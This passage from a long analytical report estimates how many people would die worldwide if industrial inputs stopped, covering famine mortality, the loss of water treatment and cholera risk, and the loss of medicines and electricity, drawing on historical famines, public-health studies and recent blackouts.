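| 60% (preindustrial yields) | 40% | 30% | 20% |

For later years, a reasonable central estimate is a harvest of about 40% of today's. Either preindustrial yields on all cropland or the milder yield loss on three-quarters of it would give roughly this amount. The three-quarters figure is a guess. Many small farms in Asia and Africa could keep working nearly all their land, while large farms in North America, Europe and Australia might manage much less than half until they had enough animals, tools and workers.

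In the first year, the harvest could be about 70% of today's if governments reserve diesel for farms and can deliver it. If they can't, the first year could be worse than later ones, because crops would ripen before farmers had a replacement for their machines. If half the cropland went out of use and yields on the rest fell by only 30%, the harvest would be 35% of today's.

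## From a smaller harvest to deaths from hunger

Without industrial inputs, the central estimate for harvests in later years is about 40% of today's. That would supply each person with roughly 1,200 kcal a day if animals kept their present share of the crops, or nearly 2,000 if people ate the animals' share as well. The number of deaths would depend on how much of this food reached people, how they shared it, how long the shortage lasted and how much disease came with it. Many estimates leave out these factors and simply calculate how many people the food could adequately feed, then count everyone else as dead.

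### Getting food from the farm to the kitchen

More than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and nearly everything they eat arrives by truck, train or ship. Dry grain is the easiest food to supply because it keeps for a year or more. At 2,100 kcal per person per day, the average that relief agencies use to plan emergency rations, a city of a million people needs about 620 tonnes of grain a day, or 25 truckloads. If the trucks drive 300 km each way, they burn about 5,000 litres of diesel, about half what the mechanised farm in the earlier example would use to grow that grain. A government that controlled the fuel and the trucks could deliver a city's grain using very little diesel.

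Replacing the trucks would be much harder. An ox cart that carries half a tonne and covers 25 km a day would take 24 days to make the round trip, so the same city would need about 30,000 carts and 60,000 oxen. Cities on rivers or coasts would be easier to supply, since boats need far less power.

The grain then needs milling and cooking. People can grind wheat by hand or boil it whole, which takes more fuel. Cooking on an open fire uses very roughly 1 kg of wood per person per day, so a city of a million people without gas or electricity would need about 1,000 tonnes of wood a day, more than the weight of its grain. Meat, milk and fish spoil quickly without refrigeration. If farmers slaughtered their animals all at once to save feed, much of the meat would rot unless people could salt or dry it.

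A city can starve while the countryside has food, because farmers hold the grain and eat first. Suppose a country of 100 people has full rations of 2,100 kcal a day for 60, and 40 of the people live on farms. If the farmers eat normally, 20 rations remain for 60 city dwellers, or 700 kcal each. If only half of that surplus reaches the city, they get 350 kcal each. Farmers may also keep extra grain in case the next harvest is worse, or because the city no longer makes anything they want to buy.

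Countries that import their food are in a similar position. Jehn and colleagues point out that China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. A surplus in one of these countries therefore helps others only if its government allows exports.

### How long people survive on too little food

The best measurements of long-term hunger come from the Minnesota starvation experiment, which the physiologist Ancel Keys began in 1944 to learn how to feed starved civilians after the war. After a 12-week control period, his 36 volunteers, all conscientious objectors, spent 24 weeks on two meals a day, mainly cereal, bread, potatoes, turnips and cabbage, while walking 22 miles (35 km) a week. Keys adjusted each man's bread and potatoes so that the group would lose about 24% of its weight.

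*Modeling transitions in body composition* (Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz, 2008) reanalysed the results for 32 of the men. Their energy intake fell from 3,492 kcal a day to an average of 1,621 in the first 12 weeks of hunger and 1,514 in the last 12.

| Group average | Before | After 12 weeks | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 69.4 | 57.3 | 52.6 |
| Body mass index (kg/m²) | 21.7 | 17.9 | 16.4 |
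| Body fat (kg) | 9.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Energy used at rest (kcal a day) | 1,608 | 1,100 | 994 |
| Score on a fitness test | 64 | 33 | 18 |

By the end, the men had almost stopped losing weight on less than half of their earlier intake. The fitted weight curve levels off at about 50 kg. They had smaller bodies to maintain and moved less, and their remaining tissue also used less energy. From lean mass alone, Hargrove and colleagues would have expected the men to use 1,486 kcal a day at rest, 50% more than they did.

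The diet severely weakened the men. Many also developed anaemia and apathy, according to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005). In a world without fuel, people weakened by such a diet would have to plough and harvest by hand. Hunger would also make cooperation harder. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* describes violent impulses and poor self-control among the volunteers, and a breakdown of social norms in real famines.

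None of the volunteers died, but they were healthy young men under medical care. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* contrasts them with prisoners in Nazi camps, some of whom lived on 400–800 kcal a day or less. A person of normal weight who drinks but eats nothing survives for two to three months on average, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike.

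A simple calculation gives an idea of what lies between these cases. Suppose an adult can draw on about 110,000 kcal of fat and muscle before dying, and uses an average of 1,500 kcal a day while doing little physical work. Then:

days of survival = 110,000 / (1,500 − daily ration in kcal)

| Daily ration (kcal) | Approximate survival time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2½ months |
| 500 | 3½ months |
| 750 | 5 months |
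| 1,000 | 7 months |
| 1,260 | 15 months |

The bottom row is the least certain. If farm work or cold raised energy use to 1,700 kcal a day, a person eating 1,260 kcal would survive about eight months. A small, inactive adult might survive indefinitely on the same ration.

People would also differ widely in how much hunger they could survive. *The biology of human starvation* (Henry, 2001) argues that women can survive to a much lower body mass index than men, partly because they carry more fat. Adult deaths usually peak later than child deaths because children need more energy for their size, according to ENN's *Dietary Treatment of Severe Malnutrition in Adults*.

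How fast people lose weight matters too. *Assessment of Nutritional Status in Emergency-Affected Populations* (Collins, Duffield and Myatt, 2000) describes Indian labourers who functioned fairly normally with an average body mass index of 16.6. The Minnesota men reached about the same figure within six months and were in an extremely poor state. A sudden cut-off would therefore disable people at weights that others have adapted to.

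### How sharing changes the number of deaths

Suppose there is enough food to give 60% of people 2,100 kcal a day. Sharing it equally would give everyone 1,260 kcal. If the richest 60% bought full rations instead, the other 40% would have nothing to eat and would die within about three months.

If food were shared equally, people would be about as underfed as the Minnesota volunteers. Men of their size doing ordinary work need about 2,600 kcal a day, and the volunteers received about 60% of that. Most healthy adults could probably survive six months of this. A second year would be far more dangerous, and many old or sick people would die sooner.

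If the shortage continues, the number of people it can support depends on how much each survivor eats:

share of people who die = 1 − (food supply per person / food eaten per survivor)

The table assumes that 1,500 kcal is the lowest average on which a population could live for years, which is optimistic if people have to farm by hand. The last column uses 2,900 kcal, today's average food supply.

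| Food supply, as a share of 2,100 kcal each | Deaths if survivors eat 1,500 kcal | Deaths if survivors eat 2,100 kcal | Deaths if survivors use 2,900 kcal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 16% | 40% | 57% |
| 40% | 44% | 60% | 71% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% | 78% |

With the same 60% supply, deaths range from 16% to 57% of the population. These totals leave out infection and the food that people eat before they die. The omitted food is a fairly small amount, because someone who lives for 110 days on 500 kcal a day eats about 7% of a full year's ration.

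Equal sharing saves the most lives only while the equal share is enough to live on. If there were food for 30% of people, equal sharing would give each person 630 kcal a day, and nearly everyone would be close to death after four months. Early deaths would leave more food for the others, but by then much of it would be gone.

### Sen's argument about entitlement

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve when they lose their entitlement to food, meaning their ability to obtain it legally by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. A food shortage is only one way people can lose this entitlement.

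If a labourer earns 10 coins a day and rice costs 2 coins a kilogram, a day's wage buys 5 kg, twice what the family needs. If the price then triples and the wage rises by only a fifth, the wage buys 2 kg and the family goes hungry, even if the country has as much rice as before.

Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had raised the price of rice much faster than rural wages.

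Critics replied that the crop statistics were too poor to support this and that the real shortage was much larger. The size of the shortage matters because a government that underestimates it will import too little food, and giving poor people money will then mostly change who goes hungry. Osmani also reviews complaints that the approach fits only some famines, neglects their earlier causes and later consequences, and is not new. Sen's definition covers only legal ways of getting food, so it deals poorly with armies that seize grain.

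Sen didn't deny that shortages cause famines, and the loss of industrial inputs would certainly cause a shortage. His argument helps predict who would die. When factories and offices close, their workers lose their wages just as food becomes scarce and expensive. City dwellers with nothing to trade for food could starve even if their country's harvest were large enough to feed everyone.

### The Dutch famine of 1944–45

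The western Netherlands lost its transport and fuel within a few months, while farms elsewhere in the country still had food. In September 1944, the Allied advance stopped at the Rhine, and the front line cut the western cities off from three food-producing provinces and the country's coal mines. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (De Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, 2023) lists the other causes: a rail strike, a temporary German embargo on inland shipping, German seizures of vehicles, severe fuel shortages and a long frost. The famine area had 4.3 million people, most of them in towns and cities.

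Before the war, manual workers ate about 3,260 kcal a day. By the end of November 1944, the official ration for everyone aged four or over was below 750 kcal. It fell to 500 kcal in January, when ice stopped the barges, and was lowest in late April and early May.

*War- and famine-related excess mortality among civilians in the Netherlands, 1944–1945* (Ekamper, Bijwaard and colleagues, 2020) compares monthly deaths with those expected from 1946–47. It finds 6,800 excess deaths in Amsterdam, 5,700 in Rotterdam and 4,300 in The Hague between September 1944 and May 1945. Counting only January to May, and leaving out about 550 deaths from a misdirected Allied bombing, gives roughly 14,500, or 0.8% of the 1.8 million people in the three cities. The wider estimate is 23,000 excess deaths in the six largest western cities up to July 1945, about 1% of the urban population.

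Far fewer people died than we would expect from the rations alone. By the formula above, an adult eating 500–750 kcal a day would survive for three and a half to five months, and the famine lasted more than five. People must have eaten a good deal more than their official rations. Even before the famine, the food administration had assumed households would find another 20% of their calories elsewhere. During the famine, many people walked or cycled to farms to barter for food. A third to a half of urban schoolchildren received at least three extra meals a week, and relief groups moved more than 40,000 children to the north-east.

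The Dutch were also healthy when the famine began and had a working rationing system, and they received large food deliveries after the German surrender in May. Cities without these advantages can lose far more of their people. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* gives a death toll of 0.7 million for besieged Leningrad and describes this as almost certainly too low. The siege trapped about 2.5 million people, so at least 28% of them died.

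### How infection multiplies famine deaths

Infant mortality in the Dutch famine cities roughly tripled, and de Zwarte and colleagues attribute most of the increase to stomach and bowel diseases. Hunger weakens the immune system and the gut lining. Infection reduces appetite, wastes food through diarrhoea and raises the body's energy needs through fever, so each condition makes the other worse. In many earlier famines, diseases such as typhus, malaria and dysentery killed more people than starvation, partly because hungry people crowded into towns and relief camps.

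Because hunger multiplies existing risks, it kills more people where disease is already common. In 1939, 34 of every 1,000 Dutch infants died before their first birthday. Tripling that rate for a year would add about 67 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 200 in a country where 100 of every 1,000 infants normally die. Untreated water would raise the starting rate everywhere.

### Deaths for each missing ration

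A rough way to compare famines is to divide the share of people who die by the share of the year's needed food that is missing. A value of 0.5 means that one person dies for every shortfall equal to two people's food for a year.

The shortfalls in the table are approximate. The Dutch figure assumes that city dwellers ate about 1,200 kcal a day, twice a typical official ration, for five months. The Leningrad figure is a guess for the first year of the siege. The Bengal rows assume a population of 60 million and compare Sen's estimate of the shortage with a larger, illustrative one.

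| Famine | Share of food missing over a year | Share of people who died | Deaths per missing ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Dutch cities, 1944–45 | 18% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Bengal, with Sen's estimate of the shortage | 5% | 3–5% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Bengal, with a larger shortage | 20% | 3–5% | 0.2 |
| Leningrad, 1941–42 | 50% | 28% | 0.6 |

If the shortfall is less than about a quarter, good rationing could keep deaths close to the Dutch ratio, while selling food to the highest bidder could raise them to close to one per missing ration.

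For a worldwide shortfall of 40% lasting more than a year, a reasonable range for the share of people who would die is 0.5 to 1.0 times the shortfall, or 20–40%. The lower end combines the 16% who would die under very strict rationing with about 4% killed by infection, as in Bengal. The upper end assumes that the richest 60% eat full rations and the rest get nothing. Deaths could reach 57% if the survivors used as much food as people do today.

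At a 60% shortfall, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.0, meaning 48–60% of people would die, because even perfect rationing could not save most of the hungry.

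## Deaths from the loss of water treatment and sanitation

If a city stopped treating its water but kept supplying it, probably well under 3% of its people would die as a result within a year. Hunger would kill far more people after a total loss of industrial inputs. The toll from untreated water would depend mainly on whether cholera arrived, whether households could boil or chlorinate their water, and whether patients could get rehydration treatment. If the pumps also stopped, the toll could be several times higher.

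### How a city's water system works

The table describes a typical system that draws on a river or lake. The quantities are rough figures for a million people who each use 200 litres of water a day, including for washing and toilets.

| Step | What happens | Inputs | How long it lasts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Pumps lift water past screens that stop debris | Electricity | Stops at once, unless water flows in by gravity |
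| Settling | Aluminium or iron salts make fine dirt clump together and sink | About 6 tonnes of salts a day | Two to four weeks, from stocks |
| Filtering | Sand traps most of the remaining dirt and germs | Electricity to flush the sand clean | A few days before the sand clogs |
| Disinfection | Chlorine kills most of the germs that pass the filter | About 400 kg of chlorine a day | Two to four weeks, from stocks |
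| Pumping | Pumps fill high tanks and keep the pipes under pressure | Electricity | About a day, from the tanks |
| Sewage removal | Sewers drain to a plant where bacteria digest the waste | Electricity for pumps and air blowers | Hours before low-lying sewers overflow |

Electricity is the most urgent need. Treating and pumping this much water takes about 100,000 kWh a day, or 4 megawatts on average. Diesel generators can often supply this for a few days. A lack of spare parts becomes a problem later, as pump seals, bearings and chlorine dosing equipment wear out over months or years. When pressure drops, dirty water from the soil gets into cracked pipes, so a supply that runs for only a few hours a day can make people ill even if the plant still works.

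Older methods of water treatment need fewer chemicals and less power. A slow sand filter passes water through a deep bed of sand without added salts or much power, but this city would need about 6 hectares of beds. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2018) reports that American waterworks of the 1910s disinfected water with 8–16 pounds of bleaching powder per million gallons. At that rate, the city would need only 200–400 kg of powder a day.

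### How many people depend on these systems

In 2024, 70% of the world's people, or about 5.7 billion, used piped water, according to the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025). About 4 billion of them lived in towns and cities. Another 25% relied on other improved sources, such as protected wells, tanker trucks and bottled water, and many of these need pumps or fuel too. Sewers served 42% of people, and treatment plants handled the wastewater of 33%.

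The programme reports that 106 million people drank straight from rivers, lakes and other surface water and 302 million used unprotected wells or springs. At least 400 million people therefore probably drank water that no utility had treated, though the programme doesn't count them directly. A much larger group, 2.1 billion people, lacked "safely managed" water, meaning water that is available at home when needed and free from contamination.

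Most of these people survive. The World Health Organization attributes roughly a million diarrhoea deaths a year to unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene. Even if all of those deaths occurred among the 2.1 billion, about one person in 2,000 would die this way each year.

A city that suddenly lost water treatment would probably do worse than places that never had it. Many people without treated water live in villages, where a contaminated well infects only a few households. They also have buckets and latrines, and are used to drawing water from particular sources. City dwellers share one pipe network, and their flush toilets stop working without water. If the sewage plant also fails, raw sewage may flow into the river that supplies the next city's drinking water.

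### How many lives water treatment saved in American cities

The best-known estimate comes from a 2005 article by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. They compared death rates in 13 American cities before and after each began to filter or chlorinate its water, allowing for nationwide changes and for each city's trend. Between 1900 and 1936 the death rate in these cities fell by 30%, from 1,935 to 1,354 per 100,000 people. They attributed 43% of that fall, and 74% of the fall in infant mortality, to clean water.

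Both figures were too high because the calculation divided a change in logarithms by a percentage change. Cutler and Miller's *Erratum* reduced them to 41% and 59%. For all deaths, the estimated effect of −0.13 in logarithms means a 12% lower death rate, which is 41% of the 30% fall.

Anderson, Charles and Rees then studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that water filtration cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40% but total deaths by only 1–3%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The published version, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), estimates that filtration cut infant mortality by 11–12% and finds no contribution from chlorination, sewage treatment or cleaner milk.

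The two teams exchanged data, so readers can see where the difference arises. The next table gives their estimates of filtration's effect on all deaths, converted to per cent. The first five rows come from Cutler and Miller's *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020), and the last from Anderson and colleagues' *Reply to Cutler and Miller* (2019).

| Version of the analysis | Fall in total death rate due to filtration |
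|---|---|
| Original 2005 data | 15% |
| Clear data errors corrected | 12% |
| Corrected data, with Anderson and colleagues' dates for when treatment began | 9% |
| The same dates, but counting part-years of treatment as whole years | 14% |
| Corrected data, with consistent population figures | 8% |
| Anderson and colleagues' method, dates and population figures, for 13 or 25 cities | 2–4% |

Copying errors had the largest effect on the infant results. Of 410 infant death counts in the 2005 data, 79 were wrong. Correcting them reduced filtration's estimated effect on infant mortality from 35% to 12%. Cutler and Miller accept this correction, so the two teams' main estimates for infants now nearly agree.

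They still disagree about total deaths, largely because of population figures. For 1910–17, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time. The Bureau had calculated these by assuming that cities were still growing as they had in the previous decade, but Detroit was growing much faster. Its published death rate for 1917 implies a population of slightly over 600,000, whereas interpolating linearly between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives over 800,000. The published rate of 1,894 deaths per 100,000 is therefore about a third higher than the 1,405 that the later census supports.

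Anderson and colleagues have the better case here, because the 1920 census revealed errors that the Bureau could not have known about in 1917. It is less clear who is right about the dates. Philadelphia opened its filters in stages between 1902 and 1909. Cutler and Miller reasonably object to Anderson and colleagues' choice of 1906, since the plant supplying most of the city's water opened only in 1909. Cutler and Miller still credit filtration with 38% of the fall in total mortality. A reduction of a few per cent in total deaths seems more likely than 12%, but the data don't rule out the larger figure.

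Even a correct figure would not directly measure the effect of losing treatment. Many households boiled their water before the city treated it, so the measured benefit of treatment is smaller than it would be for people without fuel. In NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, Anderson and colleagues report that chlorination cut infant mortality by 9% among Black families and had no observable effect among white families. One explanation they suggest is that fewer Black families could afford to boil or disinfect their water.

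The American figures also measure little of the effect of sewers, because most large cities had built them before 1900. Studies that Anderson and colleagues review found larger benefits from sewers. In Massachusetts, clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in child mortality between 1880 and 1920. In Paris, connecting a neighbourhood to the sewers added several years to its residents' life expectancy.

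### Cholera without treated water

Cholera was no longer a major killer in American cities by the time most of them built filters, so the dispute does not cover what may be the greatest danger. Cholera bacteria spread through water and food contaminated with faeces. A patient can lose up to 20 litres of fluid a day and die of dehydration within hours.

Knutsson studied an 1866 cholera outbreak in Stockholm in *The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality* (2025). About 26% of the population had filtered water at home at the time. He matched water contracts to deaths at each address and found that filtered water almost completely removed the risk of dying from cholera. Across the city, doctors recorded 2,200 cases and 655 deaths. The disease killed 42% of patients under ten, 26% of those aged 20–50 and 55% of those over 60.

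In 1892 Hamburg pumped unfiltered water from the Elbe, and cholera killed about 1.3% of its people. Neighbouring Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, but filtered it, and cholera killed about 0.2% of its people.

Rehydration has since made the disease much less deadly, as three recent breakdowns show:

- Zimbabwe, 2008–09. During an economic collapse, Harare's waterworks ran short of treatment chemicals, and in December 2008 the water authority cut off most of the capital. Burst sewers went unrepaired, and many health workers had stopped coming to work because their pay had become worthless.
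- Yemen, from 2016. War damaged waterworks, fuel shortages stopped pumps, and the government stopped paying many sanitation workers. The largest wave began in April 2017. Aid agencies opened hundreds of treatment centres, which helps explain why so few patients died, although many of the suspected cases may not have been cholera.
- Sudan, from 2024. Civil war had already disrupted water supplies when drone strikes cut power to treatment plants around Khartoum in May 2025. Residents turned to unsafe sources, and cases in the capital rose sharply.

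| Outbreak | Reported cases | Deaths | Share of patients who died | Deaths per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1866 | 2,200 | 655 | 30% | 5 |
| Hamburg, 1892 | 17,000 | 8,600 | 50% | 13 |
| Zimbabwe, 2008–09 | 98,600 | 4,300 | 4% | 0.3 |
| Yemen, 2017 | 1 million | 2,200 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Sudan, July 2024 to October 2025 | 120,000 | 3,400 | 3% | 0.1 |

The recent death rates are national averages that include places with little or no cholera, and many deaths at home went unrecorded. Imported medical supplies also kept the rates down. If factories everywhere stopped, few countries would have rehydration fluids to send, and the share of patients who die could rise towards nineteenth-century levels.

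### The dispute over child deaths in Iraq

Iraq lost much of its water treatment but kept some of its medical care. Bombing in 1991 cut electricity generation to a small fraction of its pre-war level, which stopped water pumps and sewage plants. United Nations sanctions then restricted imports of chlorine and spare parts for years.

*Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites two very different estimates of how many children died. Blacker and colleagues estimated 380,000–480,000 excess deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1998, or about 48,000–60,000 a year. Mason and colleagues put the total for 1991–96 at no more than 68,000, or about 11,000 a year.

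The higher figures depend heavily on a 1999 survey conducted with the Iraqi government, which found that child mortality had roughly doubled. In surveys taken after the government fell in 2003, mothers' reports about the same years showed no such increase. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the government had manipulated the 1999 results. The lower estimate is therefore more credible, and the claim that losing water treatment killed hundreds of thousands of children in Iraq relies on discredited data.

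Even the lower number can't be attributed to bad water alone. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a health ministry analysis suggesting that health funding fell by 90% in the 1990s. Malnutrition, which makes children more likely to die of diarrhoea, also rose.

### A city of one million without treatment for a year

Suppose a city of a million people loses all water and sewage treatment for a year, but untreated water still reaches public taps. Boiling would make it safe to drink. Heating a litre from 20°C to boiling takes 335 kJ. A kilogram of dry wood holds about 16 MJ, and an open fire delivers perhaps 15% of that to the pot, enough for 7 litres. At 3 litres per person per day, the city would burn about 420 tonnes of wood a day, on top of the 1,000 tonnes it would need for cooking. Boiling water for a year would take roughly 150,000 tonnes, the sustainable yield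 of about 30,000 hectares of woodland. Better stoves could halve this, but many households would probably run short of fuel and drink some water unboiled.

Deaths can then be estimated in two parts:

deaths = (cholera cases × share of patients who die) + deaths from other waterborne disease

The case numbers below are based on the assumption that 2–5% of people get cholera, compared with about 3.5% in Yemen in 2017. For other diseases, the lowest figure is based on the present rate of one death per 2,000 people without safe water. The two higher figures are based on the assumption that losing water treatment would cause as many deaths as filtration prevented in American cities, calculated from the 8% and 12% estimates and the 1900 death rate.

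| Conditions | Cholera cases | Share of patients who die | Cholera deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most households boil their water, and clinics can rehydrate patients | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| About half boil it, and clinics have few supplies | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| Few boil it, and there is almost no medical care | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 2,300 | 22,300 |

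The middle row, about 0.5% of the population, is a reasonable central estimate for a city that has also lost most of its fuel and medical supplies. Without cholera, deaths would fall to the 500–2,300 in the "other" column. Widespread hunger would raise all the figures.

Chlorine could prevent many of these deaths using far fewer resources than boiling. Disinfecting 3 litres of cloudy water per person each day takes about 12 kg of chlorine for the whole city, or 4 to 5 tonnes a year. A government could therefore replace 150,000 tonnes of firewood by keeping one small chlorine plant running. Neither method would stop germs that spread through food or unwashed hands. Anderson and colleagues found little evidence that filtration reduced young children's deaths from diarrhoea in summer, when such deaths were most common.

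If the pumps also stopped, people far from a river or well would have to leave within days or carry water long distances, with little to spare for washing. In July 1994, between 500,000 and 800,000 Rwandan refugees fled to the area around Goma, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where many drank untreated lake water. About 50,000 of them, or 6–10%, died within a month, mostly from cholera and dysentery. The refugees were exhausted and had almost no shelter or sanitation, so most cities would probably lose a smaller share of their people, but a large city in a dry region could lose a similar share.

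## Deaths from the loss of medicines and electricity

If medicines and electricity stopped but people still had food and safe water, roughly 5 million would die in the first month, 22 million in the first year and 180 million in the first decade. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Most of the early deaths would be among people who need dialysis or insulin. Later, most would be among people who were healthy when supplies stopped and then caught an infection, needed an operation or had a difficult birth.

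### How long patients survive without treatment

| Treatment | People who rely on it now | Typical survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilators and hospital oxygen | Perhaps 0.5–1 million at any time | Minutes to days |
| Dialysis | About 3.5 million | One to two weeks |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | 9.5 million | Days to weeks after the last dose |
| Drugs that stop the body rejecting a transplanted kidney | About 1 million | Months |
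| HIV drugs | About 32 million | Several years |
| Blood pressure drugs | About 600 million | Many years, with more strokes and heart attacks |
| Antibiotics, surgery, vaccines and care in childbirth | Everyone | Until illness, injury or labour |

Any worldwide figure for people on ventilators or hospital oxygen is a guess, since nobody counts them. Surveys of home medical equipment don't help much. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, but many of those people could manage without it for days.

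The dialysis figure is also an estimate. *Beyond solute clearance* (Rawat, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who are on dialysis or have a transplanted kidney at 4.59 million. In Europe, 61% of these patients are on dialysis, according to *The ERA Registry Annual Report 2023*. Applying that share worldwide gives 2.8 million, but transplants are rarer in most other regions, so 3.5 million seems more likely.

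Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week. *Allo-Hemodialysis* (Kotanko, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a four-hour session takes 7–16 kWh of electricity and 300–800 litres of water. A diesel generator would burn about 12 litres of fuel a week for each patient. Clinics could keep running on little fuel, but they would also need clean water, filters and tubing.

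Most of these patients live in richer countries. *Landscape of kidney replacement therapy provision in low- and lower-middle income countries* reports a median of 523 people per million on haemodialysis, the main form of dialysis, in high-income countries and 5 per million in low-income ones. In poor countries, most people whose kidneys fail already die untreated, so losing dialysis would add few deaths there.

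The figure for type 1 diabetes comes from *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*, which also estimates that 503,000 people develop the disease each year. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar. Without injections, they break down fat so fast that the by-products make their blood dangerously acidic. Some recently diagnosed patients still make a little insulin and could survive for months without injections. Tens of millions of people with type 2 diabetes also inject insulin, but most make enough of their own to survive much longer without it.

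### Insulin from factory to patient

Making insulin and getting it to a patient takes six steps, each with its own suppliers:

1. Fermentation. Genetically modified yeast or bacteria make the protein in steel tanks. They need sugar, salts, sterile air and a source of nitrogen, often ammonia from the Haber-Bosch process. Electricity runs the stirrers, compressors and cooling.
2. Purification. Workers separate the protein from the microbes, cut it into its final form with enzymes and filter out impurities. This takes very pure water, special resins and solvents.
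3. Mixing. The factory adds zinc, which makes insulin more stable, and a preservative such as metacresol, which comes from petroleum or coal tar.
4. Filling. Machines in sterile rooms fill glass vials or cartridges and seal them with rubber and aluminium. The glass comes from furnaces that run day and night.
5. Cold storage. Warehouses and pharmacies keep insulin at 2–8°C, at which it lasts two to three years.
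6. Transport. Aircraft and refrigerated trucks carry it to pharmacies. Patients also need syringes or pens, and test strips to choose the right dose.

An adult who injects 40 units (1.4 mg) of insulin a day uses only about half a gram a year. All people with type 1 diabetes together need about 5 tonnes a year, enough to fill roughly 140 million vials. Three companies, Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi, make most of the world's supply in a few plants. A government could keep people with type 1 diabetes alive by protecting very few plants, as long as it also protected the suppliers of glass, resins and solvents.

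Losing refrigeration would be less serious than losing production. Unopened human insulin keeps nearly all its strength for about six months at 25°C and two months at 37°C. Reserving insulin for people with type 1 diabetes could stretch stocks further. If they use a quarter of all insulin, a four-month supply for everyone would last them 16 months, though only with refrigeration. This rationing would harm some people with type 2 diabetes but save far more lives.

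Until the 1980s, companies extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. One patient needed about 70 pigs a year, so 9.5 million patients would need about 665 million, a little under half of the pigs now slaughtered each year. Slaughterhouses would have to chill the glands quickly, and factories would need alcohol and acid to extract the insulin. If farmers killed most of their pigs to save grain, this source would also disappear within about a year.

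### Short blackouts in New York and Spain

Blackouts give the best direct evidence of what losing electricity does, although hospitals usually have generators and the power soon returns. The blackout of 14–15 August 2003 hit New York during hot weather. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in the city on those days with the number they expected from daily records for 1987–2005, allowing for weather, season and day of the week. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28–287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12–41%), for a total of about 90 extra deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, whereas it should have fallen below normal if the blackout had only brought forward by a few days the deaths of people who were already dying.

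The evidence from Spain is weaker. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours in mild weather, and the two governments confirmed eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained a statistical model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used it to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over three days (95% interval 28–300), an increase of 2.4%. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. Portugal had no clear increase. Over the full week, the Spanish excess shrank to 72, with an interval that includes zero. Some of those who died may have had only days to live even without the blackout, or the longer period may have hidden a small effect.

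Spain's own monitoring system had produced a similar estimate a year earlier. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over three days (−35 to 330). Of the 162 three-day periods they checked at the same time of year, 11 had a larger excess. Chance alone could therefore explain the Spanish figure, though the New York result makes a real effect more plausible.

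### Cold and heat

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid. About 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The state's final count was 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia (Svitek 2022). Another 8% were from carbon monoxide, which generators and stoves give off. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* reports that 25 people died because the storm made an existing illness worse, in some cases by interrupting dialysis or oxygen.

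The true toll was probably much higher. The state counted only deaths that a doctor or coroner had linked to the storm, so a heart attack after a breathing machine failed could be recorded as an ordinary heart attack. The economist Ariel Karlinsky compared all deaths with the number expected and found an excess of 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Covid was killing many Texans at the time, which makes the expected number harder to estimate. But Karlinsky found no similar excess in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their power, so the blackout probably caused most of the excess in Texas.

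*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. Two to five weeks after the storm, homes that had lost power or water had 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 residents each week than expected from the trend in other homes. Normal mortality was about 4 or 5 per 1,000. The increase was 6 per 1,000 in homes that had lost both, but there was no clear rise in homes that had lost only one. The comparison excludes the week of the storm and the week after, so it misses the most immediate deaths.

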